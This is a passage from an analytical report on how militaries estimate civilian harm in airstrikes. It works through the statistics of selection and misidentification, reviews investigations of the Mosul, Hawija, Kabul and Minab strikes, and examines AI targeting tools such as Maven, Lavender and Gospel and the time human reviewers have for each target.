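Even with perfect counts, researchers would have outcomes only for strikes that went ahead, which creates a selection effect. If estimates contain random error and approvers refuse the strikes with high estimates, the remaining strikes will on average do more harm than predicted, even if the estimation method is unbiased across all proposals.

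Suppose staff propose 270 strikes. A third would cause three civilian casualties each, a third would cause five and a third would cause seven. Within each group, the estimates are correct for a third of the strikes, two too low for another third and two too high for the rest. Approvers refuse every strike with estimated casualties above a threshold of five.

| Casualties each strike would cause | Estimates (30 strikes each) | Approved strikes |
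|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 3 and 5 | 90 |
| 5 | 3, 5 and 7 | 60 |
| 7 | 5, 7 and 9 | 30 |

Across all 270 proposals, both the average estimate and the average harm are five, so the method is unbiased overall. For the 180 approved strikes, the averages are:

predicted = (30 × 1 + 60 × 3 + 90 × 5) ÷ 180 = 660 ÷ 180 ≈ 3.7

actual = (90 × 3 + 60 × 5 + 30 × 7) ÷ 180 = 780 ÷ 180 ≈ 4.3

The approved strikes cause 120 (18%) more casualties than predicted. They include every strike whose estimate was too low, but only some whose estimate was too high. The 90 refused strikes would have caused an average of 6.3 casualties instead of the predicted 7.7, but this overestimate never appears in the records because nobody carried out those strikes.

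A calibration study could correct part of this. In the example, strikes with an estimate of one cause three casualties, those with an estimate of three cause an average of four, and those with an estimate of five cause an average of five. If analysts adjusted future estimates accordingly, the average prediction for approved strikes would match the average harm. They could not learn how to adjust estimates of seven or nine, because those strikes would have no outcomes. In a real campaign, senior commanders would approve some such strikes, but these would probably be unusual.

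The US military's decision to drop casualty thresholds in 2018 would not have ended this selection effect. Commanders can still refuse strikes with high estimates, and planners who compare several weapons may choose the one with the lowest estimate partly because that estimate is too low. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has published the size of the random error in real estimates. The method also rounds radii up and uses high population figures, which tend to make estimates too high. If researchers found that approved strikes did more harm than predicted, they would have to allow for selection before attributing the difference to errors in the tables.

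### When the target is misidentified

According to a note by the Joint Chiefs, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, an error that better weapon data can't fix. The note cites only "operational feedback" and gives no figures or dates. It also refers to incidents, not casualties, so a few strikes on correctly identified targets in crowded buildings, such as the 2017 strike on two snipers in Mosul, could still account for many of the deaths.

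Suppose a force bombs 100 isolated houses, each with eight people inside whom analysts have identified as fighters. The weapon model is perfect and correctly predicts that each bomb will kill everyone in the house and nobody outside it. The estimate of civilian casualties is zero every time. If the analysts are right about 95 houses and wrong about five, the strikes kill 40 civilians:

100 × 0.05 × 8 = 40

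A better blast model would not have saved any of these civilians. The official method excludes doubt about a target's identity from its casualty estimate. Including the 5% chance of misidentification would have given an average of 0.4 civilian casualties per strike.

The same mistake can also make the later casualty count wrong. If the force still believes the 40 dead were fighters, it will record no civilian casualties. The estimates will then appear exactly right, unless someone independently finds out who was in the houses.

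## Investigations of strikes that went wrong

Strike records can't yet show how often estimates of civilian harm are wrong. But investigators can reconstruct how a single strike failed by questioning the people involved and reading the files the approver had at the time. The four strikes examined here together killed more than 300 people, nearly all civilians. The account of each strike covers what staff predicted, what the approver saw, what was missing, and whether a better impact preview would have changed the decision.

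### A building in Mosul

On the morning of 17 March 2017, Iraqi soldiers advancing into the al-Jadidah district of Mosul came under fire from two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building. The US-led coalition's strike cell in Erbil proposed a 500-pound guided bomb with a delayed fuze, and Brigadier General John Richardson approved it. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had stored in the building, and the building collapsed. *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017) reports that 101 civilians died on the lower floors and four died next door. Witnesses and news reports said another 36 people were in the building, but there was too little evidence to establish what happened to them.

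Richardson expected the damage to stay on the second floor. This prediction seems to have been sound for the bomb alone, which engineers later calculated should have damaged at most 16% to 20% of the structure. But the material stored at the back of the second floor was equivalent to more than four times the bomb's 192 pounds of explosive.

Nobody made a collateral damage estimate for the building just before the strike, not even an informal one. Richardson gave two reasons in documents that the US military released in 2020, according to Defense Daily. The snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi soldiers within 65 metres of the building, and pattern-of-life information suggested civilians were unlikely to be inside. But bad weather had prevented drones from filming the building for the previous two days. The documents conflict on whether the information available before the strike pointed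 to a high risk of civilian casualties.

Iraqi soldiers had been watching the building directly, but they didn't see the civilians enter either. Islamic State fighters had forced families out of their homes nearby, and a well-known neighbour had invited the families to shelter in his house. Isler concluded that Richardson "could not have predicted" that the civilians were there. The published summary doesn't mention the skipped estimate or the lost video.

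Making the estimate would probably not have revealed the crowd. An analyst could have arrived at zero by accepting the pattern-of-life information, or at nine by using a standard population table with an invented floor area of 3,000 square feet and three people per 1,000 square feet. Nine is far below the true number, but it might have prompted the staff to look again or choose a smaller weapon. They had a 285-pound bomb available, and versions of the 500-pound bomb designed to cause less collateral damage. The strike director told investigators that the cell usually kept those versions for protected buildings such as schools and hospitals. It is unclear whether a smaller explosion would have left the stored explosives intact.

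A preview that showed uncertainty might have helped more. Suppose that the staff had given a 20% chance that 100 people were sheltering in the building, and that observers would have noticed a group that large half the time. After the observers saw nobody, the chance would have been:

(0.20 × 0.5) ÷ (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80) = 0.10 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 11%

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the report "no civilians seen" can leave out. An approver who hears it may picture an empty building, but one who is told of a one in nine chance that 100 people are inside has to weigh that risk against the value of killing two snipers.

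Isler judged that Richardson would have refused the strike if he had known about the civilians, which suggests that better information about who was there would have mattered. John Emery, the scholar who criticized the reliance on computed estimates, told Defense Daily that the United States had been negligent in not making a proper estimate. He argued that it should have used the smallest possible munition, even if that might not have destroyed the target. On the military side, Isler held that leaving the snipers in place would have caused an unacceptable number of casualties in the Iraqi force.

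### The bomb factory at Hawija

Staff spent hours on the estimate for the strike at Hawija, Iraq, unlike in Mosul, where they skipped it. Just after midnight on 3 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija where Islamic State made car bombs. The explosives inside blew up and devastated the surrounding area. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter to parliament, gives a civilian death toll of at least 70. Researchers from the Iraqi organization Al-Ghad, the Dutch organization PAX and Utrecht University counted at least 85. A US executive summary, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), lists 136 destroyed buildings.

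US planners first proposed five bombs of the 500-pound class, according to the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), the independent Dutch commission that investigated the attack. The commission infers from restrictions in the files that this plan received a "high" call at level 5. Because the casualty threshold was zero, the planners switched to one 500-pound bomb and five 250-pound bombs with casings that produce fewer fragments. The new call was "low", and the official estimate was one civilian casualty by day, the site's guard, and none at night.

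In an email quoted by The Intercept (2022), the US chief of targets wrote that his staff had revised the plan for hours "just to make the CDE 'executable'", and he called the result "a perfectly accurate CDE call". The method is meant to lead planners to less harmful weapons, so the reworking was not improper in itself. But the changes reduced only the harm from the bombs themselves, and the method leaves out secondary explosions. The heaviest bomb was a dud. The first of the lighter bombs hit a fraction of a second later, and the factory exploded.

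"Accurate" here can only mean that the staff followed the method correctly, because they forecast zero deaths and at least 70 people died.

Lieutenant General James Terry, the US commander of the coalition force, approved the target on 29 May. A few hours earlier, a coalition targeting board had reviewed images of the site. Its documents listed neighbouring warehouses as the only collateral concern and recorded roughly six detections of homemade explosives but gave no quantities. The CIA had accepted the target during vetting but noted the potential for collateral damage because of the adjacent residential neighbourhood. The Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija could not establish whether this remark influenced the choice of bombs.

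Two Dutch officers at the air operations centre in Qatar held their country's veto. They rejected the plan to carry out the "night" strike at 21:00 because people would be outdoors enjoying the cooler air. One of them also remembered that people might walk home from a mosque through the industrial area. The US planner resisted at first, because a tanker aircraft and other support would have to be rescheduled, but then moved the strike to 23:58. The change made the strike safer even though its official estimate was already zero.

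However, their information about the area was wrong. One officer told the commission that there was no residential neighbourhood within a few hundred metres. US damage assessments recorded one about 500 feet (150 metres) north of the factory, with 25 destroyed buildings. The pilots also didn't know exactly where the residential areas were. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* notes that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own on the target, no means of verifying the American information, and no military lawyer present to advise the veto-holder. They could check the plan against Dutch rules, but they relied on the planners for the facts.

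The US Army's investigator found the strike lawful. United States Army Central's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* (2015) points out that assessments of thirteen other strikes on car-bomb and explosives facilities showed no collateral damage that would have given warning of such an explosion. This is relevant evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Some of the thirteen strikes took place after Hawija, so the planners could not have learned from them. And even if one in ten such strikes caused a disaster, thirteen in a row would pass without one about a quarter of the time:

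0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25

The chief of targets also argued that secondary effects are "impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy". Sarah Holewinski Yager of Human Rights Watch replied in The Intercept that planners can still know that explosives are present and roughly how large an explosion they might cause. Physics supports her, because the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive. A large error in the amount therefore causes a much smaller error in the distance.

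Suppose that 18 kilograms of explosive would wreck a certain kind of house at 50 feet. Larger amounts would wreck it at roughly the following distances.

| Explosive | Multiple of 18 kg | Cube root | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 kg | 10 | 2.2 | 110 feet |
| 1,800 kg | 100 | 4.6 | 230 feet |
| 18,000 kg | 1,000 | 10 | 500 feet |

The 50-foot figure is invented, and stored explosives may not all detonate together. But a planner who knew only that the factory held between 180 and 18,000 kilograms could have drawn a ring of 110 to 500 feet on the map, and its outer edge would have reached the houses to the north. According to a Dutch foreign ministry email from June 2015, the factory probably held more than 18,060 kilograms, though it is unclear whether anyone involved in the approval had that figure before the strike.

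Of the four strikes, this is the one where a better prediction of physical effects was most likely to have changed the decision. Both the US and Dutch limits were zero civilian casualties, and the Dutch officers had already objected to the time of the strike because a few people might be walking past. The targeting board also expected only a limited military gain, judging that the strike would "moderately degrade" car bomb production.

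### The wrong car and the wrong building

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike near Kabul airport hit a white Toyota Corolla. US forces believed the car carried a bomb for an attack on their troops. The car had no connection to terrorism, and the strike killed ten people, all civilians. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) reports that the military's investigation attributed the strike to a misreading of the intelligence, which included eight hours of drone video.

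Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force inspector general, presented the findings in November 2021. He found no violation of the law of war and attributed the mistake to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence so that it fits what one already believes. On video, a man loading water containers into a car looks much like a man loading explosives, and hours of such footage can make a mistaken team more confident. Said recommended placing someone in the strike cell whose job is to question the team's conclusions.

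A more accurate blast model would not have exposed this misidentification or any other, but better information about who was nearby might have stopped the strike. The inspector general reported that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, but was easy to miss unless someone was looking for one. An alert about the child could have led the approver to wait, even while everyone still believed that the car held a bomb. But the team believed that an attack was imminent, so some approvers might have gone ahead.

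The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, also began with a mistaken identification. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article based on Bloomberg reporting, puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Other counts are as high as 175.

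The building had once belonged to the military base next door. Defense One reported that a fence separated it from the base some time between 2013 and 2016, but that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change and US Central Command (CENTCOM) apparently did not validate the agency's data. The error could have been at least nine years old when the missiles hit. The 2015 instruction on collateral damage called for images no older than 90 days. An image that recent would have shown the fence, although analysts would still have needed to check what the building was being used for.

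The no-strike list depends on the same kind of record. If the file still described a military building, a search for protected places could have returned nothing even if the software worked correctly. If the school was on the list, a person or a system failed to match the entry to the target. The Pentagon has not published findings showing which of these happened.

Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March 2026, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as human. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, the school had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance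 on AI, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. These explanations don't support the newsletter's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike.

The March and September accounts may both be right. People failed to update the record years earlier, and heavy reliance on software could then have made it less likely that anyone would check it. Palantir, whose Maven software US forces used in the campaign, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir could be right in a narrow sense even if Maven displayed the school as a target, because a program that correctly displays a false record has not malfunctioned. It would still matter whether the screen showed the record's age and whether anyone had to confirm the record before the strike.

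The Pentagon has been slow to account for the strike. An investigation began in March and included interviews with service members, but the military delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, Stewart and Ali reported that members of Congress wanted the results made public (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released them as of 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

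Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that US officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible for the strike. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, but it attributes the claim to officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation.

Without the official findings, outside observers cannot establish what the approver at Minab saw. There may have been a casualty estimate, and it may have predicted the blast very accurately. But if the estimate was made for a military building, it would have given the approver no information about a classroom. A recent photograph marked with its date and a warning that nobody had verified the building's use for years would have been more likely to stop the strike.

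### What aerial images leave out

Krebs examines four US and Israeli operations between 2009 and 2021 in which analysts and commanders relied on aerial images, or on the absence of anything suspicious in them. In one of these operations, on 16 July 2014, Israeli drone operators in Gaza mistook several children for Hamas operatives. The attack killed four and injured four others, and an Israeli military investigation blamed a misinterpretation of the drone images.

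Krebs divides the problems into three groups. Technical problems come from limits on what the equipment can capture, such as how wide the view is and whether it includes colour or sound. Cognitive problems, such as confirmation bias, affect how people interpret what they see. The third group comes from how people interact with technology. Analysts may lose skills they no longer practise, or trust a machine's output when they should question it.

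According to Krebs, the picture on the screen can take the place of the people on the ground, who have no effective way to correct it. Approvers may also forget how limited the picture is. Even in clear weather, the cameras in Mosul could not have shown families already inside the building. At Hawija, satellite images showed the factory and the surrounding warehouses, but not how much explosive the factory contained.

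Aerial images provide essential information about targets and civilians, and Krebs doesn't argue that commanders would do better without them. She recommends making their limits clearer, showing disagreements over how to interpret them, giving more prominence to non-visual information, and training people to recognize these problems. At Hawija, for example, a display could have shown the CIA's remark about the neighbourhood beside the picture of the factory. Her recommendations are plausible, but the four cases don't test them.

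The cases also can't show whether aerial images do more good than harm. Krebs chose operations for which the militaries had released information about specific errors, and calls the evidence anecdotal. If a drone operator notices a child on video and calls off a strike, there may be no public investigation of that decision.

### Four kinds of failure

The errors in these strikes fall into four kinds, and several of the strikes involved more than one.

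| Failure | Strikes | What might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target: the object was not what staff believed | Kabul, Minab | An independent check of the target's identity and the age of the records |
| Wrong occupancy: staff misjudged who was there | Al-Jadidah; also Kabul and Minab | Recent observation, or a stated chance that unseen people were inside |
| Unmodelled effect: the strike caused harm that the prediction left out | Hawija, al-Jadidah | A rough range for the effect of stored explosives |
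| Ignored warning: someone had relevant information, but it did not change the plan | Hawija; possibly al-Jadidah and Minab | The warning displayed beside the estimate, with a required response |

Misidentifying a target and misjudging who is inside it can produce the same false casualty estimate, but the two errors need different remedies. At Minab, watching the building for longer could have revealed children arriving for school, which would also have shown that it was no longer part of the base. In Mosul, there were snipers in the building, and the staff needed to know who was on the floors below them.

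A building's occupants can also change after a correct estimate. In another coalition strike, described by Just Security, the collateral damage estimate was seven weeks old. Earlier intelligence had shown Islamic State members and their families using the building as temporary housing. By the time of the attack, the fighters had apparently gone, and two other families were moving out to escape nearby bombing. Nobody in the building survived. An expiry date on the estimate would have been a simple safeguard, provided that renewing it required new observations.

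A warning described as ignored may never have reached the person who needed it, or may have been considered and rejected. One of the Dutch veto-holders at Hawija told the commission that he couldn't remember anyone mentioning the CIA in any target discussion, and that officers never learned where certain information came from. Before the Mosul strike, some information apparently pointed to a high risk to civilians and some did not, so the staff may have weighed the warning and rejected it. Newsweek's report that officials ignored warnings before the Minab strike is harder to assess while the findings remain secret.

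No published finding on any of the four strikes identifies an error in predicting the weapon's blast as a cause. Engineers later supported the expectation that the bomb used in Mosul would do only local damage. More precise tables of blast and fragmentation would therefore probably not have saved the people who died in these strikes. Such tables could still help in other strikes, where a few feet determine whether a bomb wrecks the house next door.

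### The limits of investigations

These strikes drew investigations because they killed many civilians, so they can't show how often each kind of failure occurs or how much it raises the risk. Suppose a force carried out 1,000 strikes, ten ended in disaster, and video was missing before six of those ten. If video was missing before 600 of the 1,000 strikes, the disaster rate was 1% with or without it. If it was missing before only 100, the rate was 6% without video and about 0.4% with it. Investigators who looked only at the ten disasters would see the same six cases either way.

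A comparison group would help. Isler notes that the Mosul strike was the sixth of 81 weapon engagements in support of the Iraqi force that day. The files on the other 80 could show how often the staff skipped the estimate or lacked recent video, and how many of those strikes harmed nobody. The US Army's list of thirteen other bomb-factory strikes is a rare example of such a comparison, though its purpose was to judge whether the commander could have foreseen the Hawija explosion.

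Investigators also know how the strike ended. The CIA's remark about a nearby neighbourhood looks like a clear warning after Hawija, but before the strike it may have resembled remarks in many other files on urban targets. If analysts attached the same comment to a hundred targets and ninety-nine of those strikes harmed no civilians, approvers would have had some reason to discount it. The legal standard is meant to limit hindsight by assessing commanders on the information they had. But a finding that a strike was lawful doesn't show that the prediction was good, or that the next approver should receive the same preview.

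Militaries often investigate themselves. Isler held a senior post in the coalition's air organization when he investigated the coalition's strike in Mosul. The post gave him access to classified records and the expertise to interpret them, but it also made him a colleague of the people whose decisions he was judging. His summary became public in May 2017, but the documents about the skipped estimate and the missing video did not become public until 2020.

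An outside inquiry may depend on the military for evidence. After the Hawija strike, the Dutch detachment commander answered "no" on a form that asked about suspected civilian harm, because he had not seen "hard evidence", according to Just Security. Journalists took four years to establish that Dutch aircraft had carried out the strike. The Dutch commission then worked with heavily redacted US files and found little about the collateral damage estimate.

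The defence ministry had also told the commission that video from a Dutch F-16, filmed the morning after the attack, no longer existed because someone had recorded over it. The ministry found the video in March 2025, two months after the commission published its report, and the commission reopened its inquiry. In February 2026, the ministry told parliament that a second commission had concluded that the original had been in military archives throughout, and had found no sign that anyone had withheld it deliberately.

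## Exercises and wartime use: speed, volume and time to review

An approver may have minutes to consider a strike that investigators may later spend years examining. Armed forces are buying software to process more targets in the same time. Evidence of how this affects human review comes from exercises and wars, and both sources have limits. Decisions made in exercises don't kill anyone, while most wartime witnesses are anonymous and the records are secret.

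### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known exercise result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024 using Maven. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes this as a hundredfold cut in the time needed, but the quoted assessment supports a hundredfold cut in staff at equal performance.

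Many of the 2,000 people in the Iraq cell were probably moving information between systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that held for the Iraq cell, its staff did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. Twenty full-time analysts would do only a third as much. CSIS reports no comparison of how well the two cells estimated civilian harm.

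### The US Air Force trials of 2025

In 2025 the US Air Force ran trials called DASH in Las Vegas, in which software and human crews solved the same simulated problems. The second trial, in July, covered choosing a weapon for an already identified target. The third, in September, covered longer plans of action, such as how to route a bomber and its supporting aircraft.

| Measure | Software | People alone |
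|---|---|---|
| Second trial: time to produce options | About 8 seconds | About 16 minutes |
| Second trial: number of options | 10 | 3 |
| Third trial: time to produce plans | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
| Third trial: share of plans viable and tactically valid | 97% (best tools) | 48% |

Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the series, gave the figures for the second trial in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor when cloud would blind the sensor. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software as equal to the crews in accuracy. It also mentions a tool whose recommendations were 70% valid, a figure that one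 adjustment would have raised above 90%.

The third trial's results, which Henley (2026) reported for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, look much better, but they compare the best software with typical human performance. Because the simulation could not fully include weather, the organizers announced its effects themselves, so the 97% may not show whether the tools had overcome the problem with clouds. The organizers observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. One participating officer called some of the plans "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

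In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 70% validity, 90 of those would be unusable, and someone would still have to find them. A crew that gave each option 30 seconds would need two and a half hours for a problem it could have solved unaided in 16 minutes. In practice the crew would look only at the top few, so what it saw would depend on the ranking. Neither trial's published results include the accuracy of any estimate of civilian harm.

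### Lavender, Gospel and the 20-second check

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the Israeli military bombed Gaza so fast that it ran short of prepared targets. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the military refilled its list with Gospel, a machine-learning system that searches intercepted messages, satellite images and other data for tunnels, rockets and similar targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had previously found 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, but the share that software proposed is unknown.

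A second system, Lavender, rates people. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the system gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that it uses positive unlabeled learning. The algorithm learns the traits of people whom the military already regards as militants, such as membership of a particular chat group, then looks for those traits in everyone else. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 names.

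About two weeks into the war, the officers said, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged 90% of them correct. The army then approved general use of the list. At that error rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

The sample shows the error rate only for the cutoff score in use at the time. An officer the magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, they attacked people with lower scores. A lower cutoff adds people the software rates as less likely to be militants, so the error rate would probably rise.

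The officers said the only identity check left for suspected junior militants was confirming that the target was a man. B. spent about 20 seconds on this check, sometimes listening to a voice. It can catch a woman whom the software marked by mistake, but not a militant's brother who has inherited his phone, an error B. described as common.

B. also did "dozens" of these checks a day. At 20 seconds each, sixty checks would take 20 minutes, so on this account they were short because the procedure required nothing more. A longer shift or a second officer would not have caught the case of the brother with the phone unless the army had also changed what officers had to look for.

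### Thresholds that gave permission in advance

US practice used a casualty threshold to send strikes to a more senior approver, whereas in the Gaza accounts the threshold was the number of civilians officers could put at risk without asking. Two of the officers told +972 Magazine that the limit for a junior militant in the first weeks was 15 or 20 civilians. B. said it fell to five for a time, which made attacks on family homes very difficult, and then rose again. In strikes on some senior commanders, the army accepted a risk to more than 100 civilians.

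The New York Times reached similar findings in December 2024. Reuters reported in *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* that mid-ranking officers could approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Country News reported that the military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told The Washington Post that the accepted figure in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant.

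Lawyers objected to setting a single limit on civilian deaths for a whole class of targets. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, said in The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate in one strike and clearly disproportionate in another.

Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* notes that The New York Times used Airwars data on 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The data show that very deadly strikes were common, but not what the approvers expected, because the military has not released its estimates.

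### Estimating who is at home from phone signals

A limit of 20 restrains an approver only as well as the estimate behind it. For this the Israeli military reportedly relied on averages. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* explains the method. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each several city blocks in size, and compared current phone and Wi-Fi use in a sector with the level before the war. Officers then assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate:

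expected occupants = prewar residents × share of phone use remaining

If a house had ten residents before the war and phone use in its sector had halved, it was counted as having five. Sources told +972 Magazine that officers in earlier wars had watched a house to check how many people were inside, but that nobody did so in this war, to save time.

The Washington Post describes a version that reduced the impact preview to a single traffic-light colour. A soldier's unit used it to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The light turned green when estimated occupancy was 25% or less, and the file could then go to a commander. Because the light depended on a percentage, it would turn green both for a house where two of eight residents remained and for a tower where 50 of 200 did.

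Dead batteries could also turn the light green. Israel had cut Gaza's power lines and its only power station had stopped. Suppose that half the people in a sector have left, and that half of those who stayed can't charge their phones:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

The software would report 25% occupancy when the true figure was 50%.

The population figures may have been out of date too. Human Rights Watch found data for the 620 blocks, apparently posted by mistake, on an Israeli military website. The population figures in the data matched a ten-year-old census. The organization could not confirm what the military used them for.

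An estimate can be correct for a whole sector and still be badly wrong about one building. For example, a sector might have 100 houses with ten residents each. If half the residents leave and the other 500 crowd into the 20 safest houses, those houses hold 25 people each. The formula gives five people for every house. Its total of 500 is right, but 80 houses are empty and the other 20 each hold five times the estimate. Officers would also tend to strike occupied houses, because they reportedly used a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" to learn when a marked man had entered his home. If he is sheltering with the others, a strike under a limit of 20 would go ahead on an estimate of five and hit 25 people.

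Just Security compares the method with the Allies' wartime estimate of German tank production. Statisticians used the serial numbers of captured tanks to estimate production at 246 a month, when the true figure was 245 and intelligence reports put it at 1,400. They needed only a total, though, while someone approving a strike needs to know how many people are in a particular house.

The estimate could also be out of date by the time the bomb fell. One source told +972 Magazine that a man was at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed his house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved out with his family, and two other families were in the building. Just Security expects the military to argue that nothing better was feasible early in the war and that a rough estimate is better than none. That is a weak defence of a strike seven hours after the alert, in a territory that Israeli drones watched around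 the clock, though it may hold for some other strikes.

The military also did not collect the data that would have shown that a model was inaccurate. The sources said it no longer checked, after strikes on junior militants, how many people had been killed or whether the target was among them.

### Weighing the testimony against the official replies

The Israeli military rejects much of this. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using any AI that predicts whether a person is a terrorist. Its directives require an independent check by an analyst, and its procedures call for an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm. It told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage. JTA's *IDF loosened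 rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* reports that the military acknowledged to The New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but said it had followed the law.

Much of the statement concerns what the directives require, while the officers were describing what they did, so both accounts can be true. The statement's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch cites a presentation from February 2023, before the war, in which the head of AI at Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Three people also told The Washington Post about Lavender's scores.

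Fortune (2024) could not verify the account of +972 Magazine's unnamed sources. They have reason to stay anonymous, since Israelis who describe military technology without permission commit a crime, but their anonymity prevents outsiders from checking what each person was in a position to see. The Guardian's report relies on the same six officers, so it is not independent confirmation. The New York Times conducted more than 100 interviews of its own, and The Washington Post more than a dozen. The raised thresholds and the phone-based estimates therefore rest on much broader evidence than the figure of 20 seconds, which is one officer's description of his own work.

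Kahn and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about an experiment with US cadets, write in a footnote that the story that reviews lasted seconds was "likely incorrect". They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. They cite a Washington Post investigation that found vetting took between three minutes and five hours. But the same investigation reports that commanders cut the required human intelligence from two pieces to one, that some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any corroboration, and that at times the only check was that the target was male. The investigation supports the claim that very short reviews happened, but shows that they were not universal.

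Kahn and colleagues make a stronger case about the role of commanders, and +972 Magazine's own account supports it. People chose the cutoff score, accepted a 10% error rate and raised the casualty threshold. An officer who follows an order to treat the list as correct is not showing automation bias in the usual sense, because superiors had already decided to trust the machine. Warning that officer about bias would change little. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully test the claims without access to the systems.

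### Iran and the count of 5,000 a day

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven existed. The pace then fell, and the average over the whole 38-day air war was about 340 a day.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 with them. US forces struck about one-fifteenth as many targets on an average day. An anonymous official quoted in Manson's book also claims a fivefold gain in speed from language models. Neither claim comes with an error rate or a definition of "process", which could mean anything from drawing a box round a truck to completing a file for approval.

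Manson worries more about the work behind the commander's final decision than about the decision itself, because at this speed staff are losing the ability to cross-check that work. She describes an army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little indication of why the machine had flagged each target.

Accepting a detection does not approve a strike, and others may review the target later, but they may assume that the person who clicked "accept" looked closely. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time and that special operators disconnected the software. Users had good reason to distrust it then, but as the error rate falls, accepting a detection becomes correct nearly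 every time and the rare mistake is harder to notice.

The anecdote is about one user, so it doesn't show how common the habit is. It still carries some weight, because people who work on a military project have little reason to invent an unflattering story about themselves.

### How much time each target gets

No military has published its review times, so the numbers below are invented. The calculation itself is simple:

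time per check = (people on duty × minutes in the day × share of time spent on review) ÷ (targets × checks per target)

With 20 people on duty around the clock, who do nothing but review 1,000 targets a day, each target gets almost half an hour:

(20 × 1,440 × 1) ÷ (1,000 × 1) = 28.8 minutes

| People on duty | Share of time on review | Targets a day | Checks per target | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
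| 20 | 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 50% | 1,000 | 1 | 14 minutes |
| 20 | 50% | 1,000 | 2 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 50% | 5,000 | 2 | 86 seconds |
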